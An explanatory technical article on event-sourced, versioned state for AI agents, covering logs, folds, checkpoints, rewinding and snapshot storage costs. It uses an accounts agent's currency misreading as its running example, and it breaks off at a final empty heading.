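# Versioned, event-sourced agent state: rewinding an AI agent to a known-good point

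## Agent state, late-discovered errors and the idea of going back

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can carry out a task with tools that read files, run code or send messages. Versioned, event-sourced state is a way of keeping records for such agents. The program logs everything that happens, in order, and never alters an entry. It computes the agent's current state from the log and can restore the agent to its state at an earlier step. The parts of the method come from databases, business software and version control, where engineers have used them for decades. They are useful for agents because an agent can make a mistake early in a task and, if nobody notices, build a lot of plausible work on it.

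### The loop, and where the state lives

The *harness* is the program around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and stores its state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness adds the user's request to instructions and tool descriptions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer. A *step* is one model call, together with the tool call it leads to and the result.

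A model's *context* is the text it receives for a given call, made up of the instructions, the conversation and the tool results so far. Codex doesn't rely on the server to store the conversation, so it sends the full history every time, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the context nears the model's input limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary, which is called compaction.

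Much of an agent's state lies outside the context. The *scratchpad* is the notes and plans that the agent writes for itself during one task; Codex gives the model a special tool for updating its plan. *Long-term memory* holds facts and summaries that the harness retrieves in later sessions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* mentions a tool that Claude models use to write such material to files. The *workspace* is the set of files and processes that the agent can change and the harness can restore. The agent can also act on services outside the workspace, such as a mail server or a bank, but the harness cannot restore their state.

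Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, points out that a conventional framework scatters an agent's state. The objective is in a prompt, the rules are in code, the tool calls are in the framework's internals, and the outputs are in a database, while a separate memory store keeps a lossy summary of all of it. An error can end up in several of these places, with no shared history for tracing it.

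### A currency misread at step 12

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department is planning a year's payments to a Canadian supplier. At step 11 it opens the contract, which lists prices with only a dollar sign, though a later clause sets all amounts in Canadian dollars. At step 12 the model overlooks that clause.

| Step | What the agent does | Where the error sits from then on |
|---|---|---|
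| 12 | Writes in its notes that the contract is in US dollars | Context and scratchpad |
| 13 | Saves "this supplier bills in US dollars" | Long-term memory |
| 20 | Builds a payment spreadsheet on that basis | Workspace |
| 31 | Emails the supplier to confirm the yearly total | The supplier's inbox |
| 48 | Opens an invoice with "CAD" beside every amount | The error comes to light |

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, which describes a system for returning agents to earlier states, write the loop as three formulas:

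uₜ ~ π(cₜ)

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = T(sₜ, uₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, uₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here cₜ is the context at step t and sₜ is the state of the environment. The model draws its output uₜ from a probability distribution π that depends on the context, so the same context can produce different outputs. T is the environment's response to the tool call, which consists of a new state and a result, oₜ₊₁. U is the harness's rule for updating the context, which in Codex amounts to appending, except during compaction.

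Context c₁₂ is sound because it holds the contract and no false statement about it. The output u₁₂ contains the wrong currency, and the harness appends it, so c₁₃ and every later context contain the error. At step 20 the model has no need to reread the contract, because the currency is already in its own notes. Once the spreadsheet exists, the error also enters the context whenever the agent opens the file. The tool result then includes "US dollars", which looks like independent evidence.

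Long tasks give such errors more chances to occur. If each step carried an independent 1 per cent risk of a mistake, a run of 48 steps would have about a 38 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) of containing at least one. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a step that starts from a false premise is more likely to go wrong.

At step 48 the agent, or a person watching it, can write a correction, which the harness also appends. The next context then holds the contract, the false note, 35 steps of work based on that note, and one message that contradicts it. According to Zhuang and colleagues, an agent that recognises its error can only add corrective actions to the existing run, and these may not fully reverse the error's effects. The agent also has to find everything the error affected. Correcting the spreadsheet doesn't change the memory entry from step 13, which next month's session can still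 use.

Editing the old message would force the model's provider to repeat computation. The provider can reuse earlier work only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one, so a change at step 12 means processing everything after it again. Bolin reports that Codex, where possible, handles even a change of working directory by appending a message instead of editing the earlier one. The harder problem is that an edit can make the record inconsistent. If the note at step 12 were changed to "Canadian dollars", the following steps would still show the agent calculating in US dollars. Compaction, which shortens the record to save space, may not remove the error either. A summary could well keep the conclusion "US dollars" and drop the contract clause that refutes it.

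Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends that after more than two corrections on the same point, the user clear the context, which is by then cluttered with failed approaches, and start again with a better prompt. That is reasonable for a short session, but the accounts agent would lose its eleven good steps along with the bad ones, and clearing the conversation would not change the spreadsheet or the memory entry. Going back to just before step 12 would keep the good steps, provided the harness had recorded enough to restore that state.

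### Borrowings from databases, business software and version control

Database engineers worked out how to use a log to recover from failures. A database groups changes into transactions, each of which must take effect completely or not at all. For example, a transfer that debits one account must also credit the other. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method from IBM that rests on *write-ahead logging*, which requires the log record describing a change to reach stable storage before the changed data overwrites the old version there. If the machine fails between the two writes, the log still holds what the system needs to reverse or complete the change. On restart, ARIES scans the log from its last checkpoint, which in this method is a periodic record of the transactions in progress and the changed data still in memory. It repeats every logged change that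 had not reached the disk, which restores the database to its state at the moment of failure. It then undoes the unfinished transactions in reverse order. It logs each undo as a new "compensation" record, so a rollback makes the log longer.

Mohan and colleagues designed ARIES to recover from three kinds of failure: a transaction or process that fails midway, a system crash that wipes the computer's memory, and a storage device that loses its contents. All three are easy to notice, and recovery is meant to preserve every completed transaction. If a clerk entered the supplier's price in the wrong currency and completed the transaction, ARIES would restore the wrong price after every crash.

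Crash recovery for agents has the same property. In the design Anthropic describes, the harness runs the model's code in a separate container. If the container dies, the harness catches a tool-call error and passes it to the model. If the harness itself crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. An accounts agent that crashed at step 40 would therefore resume at step 40, still working in US dollars. The misreading at step 12 set off no error. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that without a test the agent can run on its own work, the user has to notice every mistake.

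*Event sourcing* fits the agent's problem better, since it deals with wrong data as well as lost data. Martin Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) describes it as storing every change to a program's state as an event, in sequence. In Fowler's example, an ordinary ship-tracking program stores only where each ship is now. The event-sourced version stores "King Roy departs San Francisco" and "King Roy arrives in Hong Kong", and derives the ship's position from these events. The program can then discard its current state and rebuild it, or work out the state at any past moment. If an event proves incorrect, the program can reverse it and all later events, insert the correct one and replay the later ones. Fowler had seen strong examples in accounting, where an account's entries already log every change to its value.

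That last capability only partly transfers to agents. King Roy reached Hong Kong regardless of what was recorded about its departure, so the later event remains true after the correction. But the model produced the accounts agent's steps 13 to 48 from contexts that contained the error in step 12, and a correct reading would have led to different steps. Correcting the currency in event 12 and replaying the 36 recorded events after it would produce the same bad spreadsheet and the same email, so the agent has to redo the work that followed step 12.

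Git, the version control system, lets developers keep both an old attempt and a new one. Webster (2005), in *Managing the Kernel Source With 'git'*, reported that Linus Torvalds began Git as a stopgap for managing the Linux kernel's source code in the absence of BitKeeper, an earlier tool. Version control helps people recover from mistakes they find late. Git's *About Version Control* lists among its uses returning a whole project to a previous state and finding out who introduced a problem, and when. Each saved version, or commit, points to a snapshot of the files and to the commit or commits it came from. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* describes a branch as only a small movable pointer to a commit. Switching back to an older branch returns the files to their earlier form, and the newer work stays on its own branch.

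### Rewind, replay and re-execution

An agent's *event log* is the ordered record of user messages, model outputs, tool calls and results. The harness adds events to the log but never changes existing ones. A harness uses event sourcing if it treats this log as the source of truth and computes the current state from it. This computation is a *fold*, which starts from an empty state and applies each event in order to the result so far. For example, the bank transactions +100, −30 and +5 fold to a balance of 75. A *snapshot* is a stored copy of the state at one point in the log, so the harness can start from there instead of from the first event. Fowler describes a system that takes a snapshot overnight and, after a crash during the day, applies only the events since then.

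A *checkpoint* is a point to which the system can return, together with the stored data needed to return there. (The ARIES checkpoint is narrower and only marks where the restart procedure begins reading.) In AgentRewind, a checkpoint is a pair, dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), the context and the environment at the same moment. The harness has to restore both so that they match. If it restored only the context, the agent would find a spreadsheet in its workspace that it had no record of making. If it restored only the files, the context would describe a spreadsheet that no longer existed.

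To *rewind* is to make an earlier checkpoint the current state. For the accounts agent, the natural choice is d₁₂, just before the misreading, so the harness needs the context as it stood after step 11. It can get this by *replay*, which means rebuilding state from recorded model and tool results without new calls. The harness reads the first eleven steps from the log and gets exactly the same text. *Re-execution* means running those steps again with new calls. The model might then word a search differently or open another file, and if step 5 had sent a message, the recipient would get it twice. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores the earlier steps from the log, so it does not repeat their outside effects.

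From step 12 onwards, the agent has to re-execute live, with new model calls, because replaying step 12 would reproduce the misreading exactly. The new call at step 12 could still repeat the error, since c₁₂ is the same context that led to it the first time, so AgentRewind adds a summary of the failed attempt to c₁₂. Some tools use "replay" to mean re-execution, so the two terms are easy to confuse.

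The new steps form a *branch*, a separate line of events that shares its beginning with another. Creating a branch is called *forking*. The old steps 12 to 48, the events between the checkpoint and the rewind, become the *abandoned suffix*. They remain in the log for anyone who wants to know what happened, but the harness no longer builds the context from them.

One of those abandoned steps, the email in step 31, still affects the supplier. It is an *external effect*, a change the harness cannot undo, so the agent can only offset it with a *compensating action*, in this case a second email with the right currency.

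A *known-good point* is a checkpoint that a person or a test has judged to come before the error and be free of its effects. The log cannot supply that judgement. Torvalds made the same point in Git's *README* in April 2005, writing that an object's name identifies a known state, "just not a state that you may want to trust". For the accounts agent, the context and files at d₁₂ meet this definition. But unless the harness also restores long-term memory, the entry from the old step 13 is still there, and the agent may retrieve "this supplier bills in US dollars" a few steps into the new branch.

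## The event log and how state is computed from it

To rewind the accounts agent to the moment before step 12, the harness has to recover the state the agent had then. It computes that state from the log with a fold:

Sₙ = fold(S₀, e₁, …, eₙ)

S₀ is the empty starting state, e₁ to eₙ are the first n events in order, and Sₙ is the state that results. At each event, a function called *apply* takes the current state and the event and returns the next state:

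Sₖ = apply(Sₖ₋₁, eₖ)

If `apply` always returns the same output for the same input, the same log always gives the same state, and the state after 23 events is the fold of the first 23.

### Seven events from the accounts agent's log

Suppose event 1 holds the instructions and the user's request, and every step then adds two events, the model's output and the tool's result. Step 11 consists of events 22 and 23, step 12 of events 24 and 25, and step 13 of events 26 and 27. For simplicity, the state in this example has only two parts, the context and the notes in the scratchpad. Apply appends the content of every event to the context. When an event is the notes tool's confirmation of a new note, Apply also adds that note to the scratchpad.

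| Event | Author | Log entry | Context after the event | Notes after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Request for a plan of the year's payments | Instructions and request | Empty |
| 22 | Model | Call to open the contract | The above, steps 1 to 10 and this call | Empty |
| 23 | Tool | Text of the contract | Adds the contract | Empty |
| 24 | Model | Call to write the note "contract is in US dollars" | Adds the call, with the wrong currency | Empty |
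| 25 | Tool | Confirmation, repeating the note | Adds the confirmation | "Contract is in US dollars" |
| 26 | Model | Call to save "this supplier bills in US dollars" | Adds the call | Unchanged |
| 27 | Tool | Confirmation of the memory entry | Adds the confirmation | Unchanged |

The wrong currency enters the context at event 24, when the model makes its request, and the notes at event 25, when the tool carries it out. S₂₇ therefore has the error in both the context and the notes. The context in S₂₃ is c₁₂ in the earlier formulas. Event 27 also records a change to long-term memory, which this two-part state leaves out. A fold can restore only the kinds of state that `apply` has rules for.

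The harness could instead start from S₂₇ and undo events 27 to 24 in turn. Fowler's *Event Sourcing* explains that this works only if the program has stored enough information to reverse each event. It can reverse "add $10 to the account" by subtracting $10, but it can't reverse "set the account to $110" unless it stored the old balance. If the accounts agent had overwritten an earlier note at step 12, event 25 would have the same problem. Folding forward from the start or from a snapshot gives the same result without reversing events, so Fowler treats reversal as a way to save time when there are only a few events to undo.

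### What an event has to hold

A full entry for event 24 would look something like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Order number | 24 |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Author | The accounts agent's model |
| Cause | Event 23 |
| Type and payload | Tool call: write the note "contract is in US dollars" |
| Model version | The exact release that produced the output |
| Prompt version | An identifier for the instructions and tool descriptions in use |
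| Format version | The version of this list of fields |

The order number is separate from the time because two events can have the same timestamp, and computer clocks sometimes jump backwards. It also records the order of results when several tools ran at once. Stately's *The event log*, the documentation for an agent library still in alpha, describes logging results in the order they finished, so that a replay repeats that order. The library also guards against two copies of a harness resuming the same agent. Each copy must give the log length it expects when it appends an event, and the store rejects the append if that length is out of date.

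In Nakajima's ActiveGraph, the cause field points to the event that triggered the current one. In a simple loop, each tool result triggers the next model call, so the field mostly repeats the order of the log. It wouldn't show that the spreadsheet at step 20 relied on the note from step 12. ActiveGraph captures more of these dependencies by linking each claim the agent produces to the document and evidence behind it, which requires the agent to work in claims and links instead of free text.

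The fold does not use the model and prompt versions, since the output itself is already in the log. They help a person find out why the model misread the contract, and whether other agents with the same instructions are likely to do the same. An ActiveGraph request event, for example, names the model and its sampling settings and includes a hash of the whole request. (A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data almost always produces a different code.)

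The harness has to record in the event payload whatever apply could not recompute. That includes everything the user typed, the model's outputs (because the same context can produce different ones), and tool results (because a file or web page may have changed since). Fowler gives an example close to the accounts agent's work. A program looks up an exchange rate on 5 December and replays the event on 20 December. The replay needs the rate from the 5th, so the program must have stored it.

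Clock readings and random values are easier to overlook. Suppose the harness puts today's date in the instructions, and apply reads the date from the computer's clock. If someone folds a March log in May, the context will contain a date in May, which the model never saw. ActiveGraph therefore bars the code that reacts to events from reading the clock or generating random values directly, and requires it to take the time from the event's timestamp. Nothing checks the rule in advance, so a violation goes unnoticed until a strict replay, which compares the new events with the recorded ones, finds a difference.

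The opposite mistake is to log too much. Stately warns against logging events that the program generates internally in response to other events. A replay would generate them again and also read the logged copies, so each would take effect twice. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), each event instead contains the changes to make to the state, so applying an event mostly means copying those changes in.

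### Storing the decision before acting on it

A crash can happen halfway through an action. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent design from Meta that follows the write-ahead rule from databases. The harness logs the model's intended action, carries it out, then logs the result.

Event 62 is the decision to send the email at step 31, and event 63 is the mail tool's result. If the harness crashes before storing event 62, it has not sent anything, and a new harness can call the model again. If it crashes after storing event 63, the log is complete. If it crashes between the two, the log ends with a decision and no result, which shows exactly which action is in doubt. If the harness had sent the email first and logged it afterwards, a crash between sending and logging could have left no trace of the email in the log, and the new harness would probably have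 sent a second one.

Even with this write order, a crash just before the email goes out and a crash just after it leave identical logs, so the harness can't tell from the log whether the email was sent. It can check the sent folder, if the mail service has one. It can also attach a unique key to each request, which makes retrying safe if the service ignores a second request with the same key. Balakrishnan and colleagues' design aims to run each action at most once, so a restarted harness never repeats the last action automatically. Instead, it logs the restart, and the model inspects the log and the environment and proposes how to finish or undo the work. The design allows only one action at a time, so at most one can be in doubt.

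A model has to do this because the database method assumes a known way to undo or redo every change, but an agent's action can be any code the model has just written. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' test, an agent working through a long file-checksum job resumed without repeating any completed work. They don't claim a guarantee, because the model can misjudge the state of the world.

### Resuming, rewinding and forking as one calculation

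L3M, an agent runtime from Amazon (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), goes further than most systems by using the fold to decide what the agent should do next. It stores its log in Git, and a single component, the sequencer, writes to it. The log begins with the instructions and then records messages, tool calls, results, budget changes and rewinds. When a model reply arrives or a tool finishes, the sequencer appends that fact and folds the log to choose the next step, such as calling the model or ending the turn. It stores this decision before starting the work. After a crash, the next process closes whatever the old one left open and continues with the same routine, so L3M has no separate procedure for resuming.

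The model's input is also a pure function of the log, meaning it depends only on the log's records. L3M computes the text afresh and never edits a conversation. It leaves out records the model doesn't need, such as token counts, then converts the result into the format the model provider expects.

This makes a rewind just another record. If the user rewinds the accounts agent after step 48, whose last event is number 97, the harness appends event 98, "rewind to event 23". On reaching it, the fold drops everything after event 23:

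fold(S₀, e₁, …, e₉₇, rewind to 23) = fold(S₀, e₁, …, e₂₃)

Events 24 to 97 become the abandoned suffix, and the new attempt at step 12 starts with event 99. A fork uses the same calculation but gives the history up to event 23 to a new agent, while the original agent keeps its own state. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that nothing after the target of a rewind remains in the model's input.

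The equation holds only for the conversation. L3M restores files separately, from saved copies, and cannot undo external effects. A crash between an external effect and the record of its result still leaves the doubt described above. The claim about the model's input is also slightly incomplete, because L3M adds a few model-specific notes to each request without logging them. Rebuilding a request exactly therefore also requires the right version of those notes and of the formatting code.

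Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each, but did not measure whether rewinding helps. L3M scored 41.7 per cent, against 59.5 per cent for Claude Code with the same model, and used about 7.7 million tokens per success, against 4.4 million. They attribute the gap to prompts and context management that they had not yet tuned. Their proofs are good evidence that the fold does what they intended, but the benchmark results provide little evidence for or against a design based on logs.

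### Shortening the context without losing the text

Compaction replaces old messages in the model's context with a summary, but the event log can still be append-only if it keeps the originals. Anthropic notes that removed messages are recoverable only if the harness stored them, and its Managed Agents service stores them in the session log. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, that log holds every model call, tool call and result, so a whole run can be reconstructed from it.

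The OpenHands SDK, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, stores each summary of past events as another event in the log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) divides events into two groups. The first group is sent to the model and consists of instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results, errors and summaries. The second is internal and includes pauses, changes to settings, requests to shorten the history and records of which events a summary replaces. Before each model call, the SDK uses those records to replace events in the history with their summary, but the log keeps every event.

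Suppose the accounts agent's harness had summarized the history at step 25 and left out the contract. Event 23, with the clause about Canadian dollars, would still be in the log. A rewind to event 23 would restore the full text because the fold would stop before the summary. A harness that had overwritten the old messages could not restore it.

Wang and colleagues ran the new SDK beside the old version of OpenHands for 15 days in production. Errors in the system itself fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations. Event sourcing probably contributed little to this drop, since the errors that disappeared came mostly from network connections between two components that the new version runs together. Most of the remaining errors came from a bug in the shortening code, since fixed, that appeared when a model provider added new rules about the messages it would accept. Even when the log was sound,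 the fold could turn it into a conversation that the provider rejected.

Recording events took little time compared with calling a model. When Wang and colleagues passed 39,870 events from real coding runs through the storage code, the median write took 0.2 milliseconds, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

### Letting a fixed program make the changes

So far the agent has acted through tools while the harness recorded what happened. *ESAA* (Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents; dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which the agent cannot write to the project or to the log. It can only submit a structured proposal, such as a change to a named file, or report a problem. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks the proposal against a fixed format and a list of the actions allowed for that kind of task. If the proposal breaks a rule, the orchestrator logs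 a rejection. Otherwise it writes the files, appends the events and recomputes a task list from the log.

The orchestrator then hashes the result so that it can be checked later. It first puts the task list in a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spaces, so that identical content always produces identical bytes. It stores the hash of those bytes with the list. To verify the list later, the program folds the log again from the first event, hashes the new result and compares the two hashes. A mismatch means that someone changed the stored list without going through the log, or that the fold no longer gives the same result.

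The check would not have helped the accounts agent much. The hash covers the project's details and its tasks, including the names of files but not their contents, so changing every figure in the spreadsheet would leave the hash the same. A proposal with the wrong currency would also pass the format check, because "US dollars" is a valid value.

The first of two case studies was a web landing page, which took 9 tasks and produced 49 events. The second was a dashboard for a medical clinic, with 50 tasks and four agents working in parallel. It produced 86 events over about 15 hours, and 31 tasks were complete when dos Santos Filho analysed it. The hash check passed in both case studies, and the orchestrator rejected no proposals.

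These results show that the design can run and that a small log can reproduce a task list. They don't show how well the checks catch errors, because neither run produced anything for the checks to catch. The first study used a set of coding tools "to simulate orchestrator behavior", so it is unclear how much of the orchestrator existed as a working program. The second log contains 30 completion events for 31 completed tasks. The extra task may have been complete from the start, but in a log meant to be the source of truth, each completed task should have a corresponding event. Neither study compared ESAA with an ordinary agent or tried to return to an earlier state. Dos Santos Filho concludes only that the design is technically feasible.

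The paper is also inconsistent about write order. Its principles require logging the event before any irreversible effect, but its list of the orchestrator's steps puts the file write first. In that order, a crash between the two steps would leave a file change missing from the log. A later paper, *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), applies the design to conversation history shared between coding agents. It allows search indexes and summaries as long as the program can compute them from the log, so an error in an index never becomes the official record.

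### When the fold gives the wrong state

The fold can reproduce only the changes that were logged. Suppose a colleague opens the accounts agent's spreadsheet after step 20 and corrects a bank reference by hand. If the harness later rebuilds the file from logged edits, the correction disappears. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider such outside changes normal, since people, other services and scheduled jobs all change an agent's surroundings while it works. The agent can cause the same problem by running a command that alters files without mentioning them in its output.

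Ordinary program code can bypass the log too. ADK's *State* describes two ways for a developer to change a stored value that look almost the same in code. The framework records the change in an event if the developer makes it through the context object that the framework passes in. If the developer instead fetches the session and edits its state directly, no event records the change, and the new value can be lost. The OpenHands SDK deliberately keeps some state, such as the agent's status and the rules for when to ask the user's permission, in a separate file that it overwrites. To resume, it loads that file and then replays the events. A rewind that shortened only the event list could therefore restore an old conversation under the current permission rules.

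Changing the apply function can also cause trouble. For example, a new version of the harness might cut long tool results to their first 2,000 words. If the currency clause comes after that point in the contract, folding events 1 to 23 with the new version would produce a context without the clause. Someone investigating step 12 would conclude that the clause was missing from the model's context, when in fact it was there and the model failed to take it into account.

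Fowler distinguishes several reasons for changing the code that processes events. If the change fixes a bug, reprocessing the old events with the new code corrects the state. If a rule itself changed over time, such as a charge that was $10 before 18 November and $15 after, the program has to keep both versions and choose by date. For the same log, an agent's harness may need the old code to show an investigator what the model saw, and the new code, with its bugs fixed, to continue the agent from event 23. Recording the harness version in each event makes that choice possible, provided the old code still runs. ADK stores the state changes in the event, which makes old results less dependent on later code, but any mistake in the original calculation then stays in the log.

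The event format can also change while old events remain in the log. ESAA used 15 event types in its first case study and 5 in its second. The first set marked a finished task with a general "task update" event, and the second used "complete". A program written only for the second set would find no finished tasks in the first log. The harness can keep the old rules alongside the new ones, or convert old events to the new format as it reads them. Neither method changes the stored log.

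Converting events cannot supply information they never held. To save space, the second version of ESAA left out file-write events, on the grounds that a reader could infer them from an agent claiming and then completing a task. A reader can infer that a write took place, but the sample entries, which give the time, action, task, agent and acceptance results, include none of the text the agent wrote. One could rebuild the task list from such entries, but the files would have to come from somewhere else.

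A team can catch some of these failures before an upgrade. Fowler suggests replaying real events in a test system and checking for the expected answers. For an agent, that would mean folding old logs with both versions of the harness and comparing the resulting contexts. In the shortened-contract example, the two contexts would differ at event 23.

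## Snapshots, storage and the cost of restoring

By step 48 the accounts agent's log has 97 events, which a harness can fold almost instantly. In *Snapshots in Event Sourcing*, Dudycz (2021) likewise says that loading a short run of events is not a performance problem in business software. Loading becomes slow when a log covers months of work, when its events carry large files, or when the harness fetches each event from a database separately. A harness that folds from the first event also repeats the whole calculation every time it restarts.

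Microsoft's *Event Sourcing* guide recommends taking snapshots at intervals when logs get long. The fold then starts from the last snapshot before the target:

Sₙ = fold(Sⱼ, eⱼ₊₁, …, eₙ)

Sⱼ is the snapshot taken after event j. Restoring the accounts agent's S₂₃ from S₂₁ requires applying two events instead of all 23.

### Four ways to store the same run

Suppose an agent's state grows by *a* bytes at each of *n* steps. A harness that stores only the log needs a·n bytes.

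A harness that saves a full snapshot at every step never has to fold anything, but it keeps saving the same text. The snapshot after step i holds i·a bytes, so the total is

a(1 + 2 + … + n) = a·n(n + 1)/2

The storage needed for full snapshots grows with the square of the number of steps. Despite this growth, *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole long-term memory at each write so that restoring is fast.

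A harness can instead keep the log and add a full snapshot every k steps. The snapshots hold a·k, 2a·k, 3a·k bytes and so on, up to a·n. If k divides n evenly, they add up to

a·k(1 + 2 + … + n/k) = a·n(n + k)/(2k)

Restoring any step then means folding at most k − 1 steps.

Shared storage keeps only one copy of each distinct piece of content, such as a message or a file. The harness stores each piece under its hash, as Git does with files, and a checkpoint is a list of hashes. If the agent reads the same unchanged file five times, the store holds one copy and each later checkpoint lists its hash five times. The combined size of the lists still grows with the square of the number of steps, but a typical hash takes only 32 bytes.

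The table applies these formulas to 500 steps of 4 KB each, with 1 MB as 1,000 KB.

| Scheme | Storage | Most steps to fold |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 2 MB | 500 |
| Full snapshot at every step | 501 MB | 0 |
| Snapshot every 25 steps, plus the log | 21 MB + 2 MB | 24 |
| Shared storage | 2 MB of content + 4 MB of lists | 0 |

Shared storage works well here, though restoring the last step requires fetching 500 pieces. The harness could shorten the lists by having each checkpoint name only its newest piece and the previous checkpoint. Restoring a state would then require following the chain back one step at a time, much like reading a log.

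### How often to take a snapshot

For the same 500 steps, the interval k has this effect:

| Steps between snapshots (k) | Size of all snapshots | Most steps to fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 MB | 0 |
| 5 | 101 MB | 4 |
| 25 | 21 MB | 24 |
| 100 | 6 MB | 99 |
| 500 | 2 MB | 499 |

Increasing k from 1 to 25 saves 480 MB and adds at most 24 steps of folding. Increasing it from 25 to 100 saves only 15 MB more and makes the longest fold four times as long. A fixed interval reduces the quadratic growth in storage but doesn't remove it. At 5,000 steps, snapshots every 25 steps would take about 2 GB, compared with 20 MB for the log. A harness could instead take a snapshot only when the log has doubled in length since the last one. The snapshots would then take less than twice as much space as the log in total, but a restore might have to fold almost half the log.

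A snapshot helps only with points that come after it. If the accounts agent's harness takes one every 25 steps, by step 48 it has only the snapshot from step 25, which already contains the wrong currency. To get back to step 11, the harness has to ignore that snapshot and fold all 23 events from the start. This is quick, but it works only if the harness has kept the early part of the log.

A snapshot also preserves any mistake in the version of `apply` that produced it. After fixing a bug in `apply`, a team should discard the old snapshots and compute new ones from the log, or the harness will keep building new states from faulty snapshots.

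### What current checkpointers save

LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, divides an agent's state into named fields called channels. LangChain, the company that makes it, says that by default each checkpoint writes the full value of every channel. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) found that LangGraph's in-memory store saves only the channels that changed. This saves little space in an agent loop, because the whole message history is in one channel, which changes at every step.

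The extra processing takes little time compared with a model call. On Sreenivasa's desktop computer, saving a checkpoint in memory took 0.2 milliseconds of processor time at the first step and 0.99 at the fortieth. In a separate test with deployed agents, the median wait for a model reply was about 2.7 seconds. A remote database would add a network delay to each save.

Disk use is a bigger problem. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what eight agent frameworks left on disk in their documented configurations. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB file 25, 50, 100 or 200 times, and the paper fitted storage to a power of the number of rounds, where an exponent of 1 means linear growth and 2 means quadratic growth. The three frameworks that saved the full history at every step had exponents of 1.95 (AutoGen), 1.88 (LlamaIndex) and 1.74 (LangGraph). Agno, which limits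 how much history it carries forward, had an exponent of 0.98. A 200-round run could leave 323 MB on disk, although 200 copies of the file would take only 0.4 MB.

Most of this data is repeated. In another test, agents answered questions about 600 KB of documents, and LangGraph saved an average of 5.1 MB per task. When Yu and colleagues moved the data into shared storage, it took up 0.5 MB. Across the seven frameworks that saved anything, shared storage was 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller and could be used to reconstruct the conversation as well as the original files could. Yu and colleagues present the shared storage as a proof of concept rather than a finished system.

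LangGraph's optional `DeltaChannel`, still in beta, works like the snapshot-every-k scheme. It stores only what each step added, with a full snapshot at intervals. LangChain's *DeltaChannel* reference page gives a default of 100 updates between snapshots and a limit of 5,000 rounds of the agent's graph, so that a channel that rarely changes still gets a snapshot. *Delta Channels* (Runkle, 2026) describes LangChain's own benchmark, in which a simulated 200-turn coding session took 5.3 GB with full snapshots and 129 MB, or 41 times less, with a snapshot every 50 steps. The formulas above imply that the ratio approaches k, here 50, as a run gets longer. The benchmark used a scripted model and invented file sizes, so it is better evidence of how storage grows than of what a typical session needs.

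If checkpoints store only changes, each one depends on earlier ones. LangChain warns developers who connect their own database that if the database fails to find an earlier checkpoint, the affected channels can come back empty with no error. The accounts agent might then resume at step 11 with no conversation. With full snapshots, a missing checkpoint would prevent only a return to that point.

LangGraph also lets developers choose when it saves. In "sync" mode it writes each checkpoint before starting the next step. In "async" mode it writes while the next step runs, so a crash can lose a checkpoint. In "exit" mode it saves only when the run stops, which is fastest but leaves no intermediate checkpoints. An accounts agent running in that mode could not return to its state at step 11.

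### Paying for the restored context

Rewinding an agent can take time and money because the harness has to rebuild the state from the recorded events, the model has to process the restored context, and the agent has to repeat the steps that came after the restored point.

Folding needs no model calls and takes little compute. In an ordinary agent loop, however, the next model call has to include the restored conversation, and the provider charges for that input. This charge applies even in Nakajima's example of forking a 200-step run at step 150, where Nakajima describes the first 149 steps as free.

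Prompt caching reduces this charge. The provider stores the values the model computed for each token (a word or part of a word) and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. This works because each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching mistakes in agents, puts the usual price of cached input at about a tenth of the normal price. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), which covers 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, caching reduced costs by 41 to 80 per cent. Some newer models have larger discounts. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached input for Claude Fable 5.2 at a fortieth of the normal input price.

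A rewind to step 11 suits this arrangement because the restored context, c₁₂, is the text the harness sent for the original step 12, and every later prompt began with it. If the rewind happens soon after step 48, the provider probably still has the values.

The harness can easily lose that advantage. If someone responds to the error by adding "check every contract for a currency clause" to the instructions at the top of the prompt, everything after the change has to be processed again. Putting the same sentence after the restored conversation keeps the cached part intact. Changing a tool's definition is worse, since tools come first in the prompt and Anthropic notes that editing them invalidates the entire cache. Compaction can also interfere. If the harness replaced the early messages with a summary at step 25, later prompts no longer began with c₁₂, so they did not refresh its cache entry.

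Cached values also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and each use renews the period. For its newer models, OpenAI guarantees at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. A person who finds the currency error the next morning will usually have to pay to process the context again. The rewind still works because the harness restores the text from its own log, not the provider's cache.

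### The price of going from step 48 back to step 11

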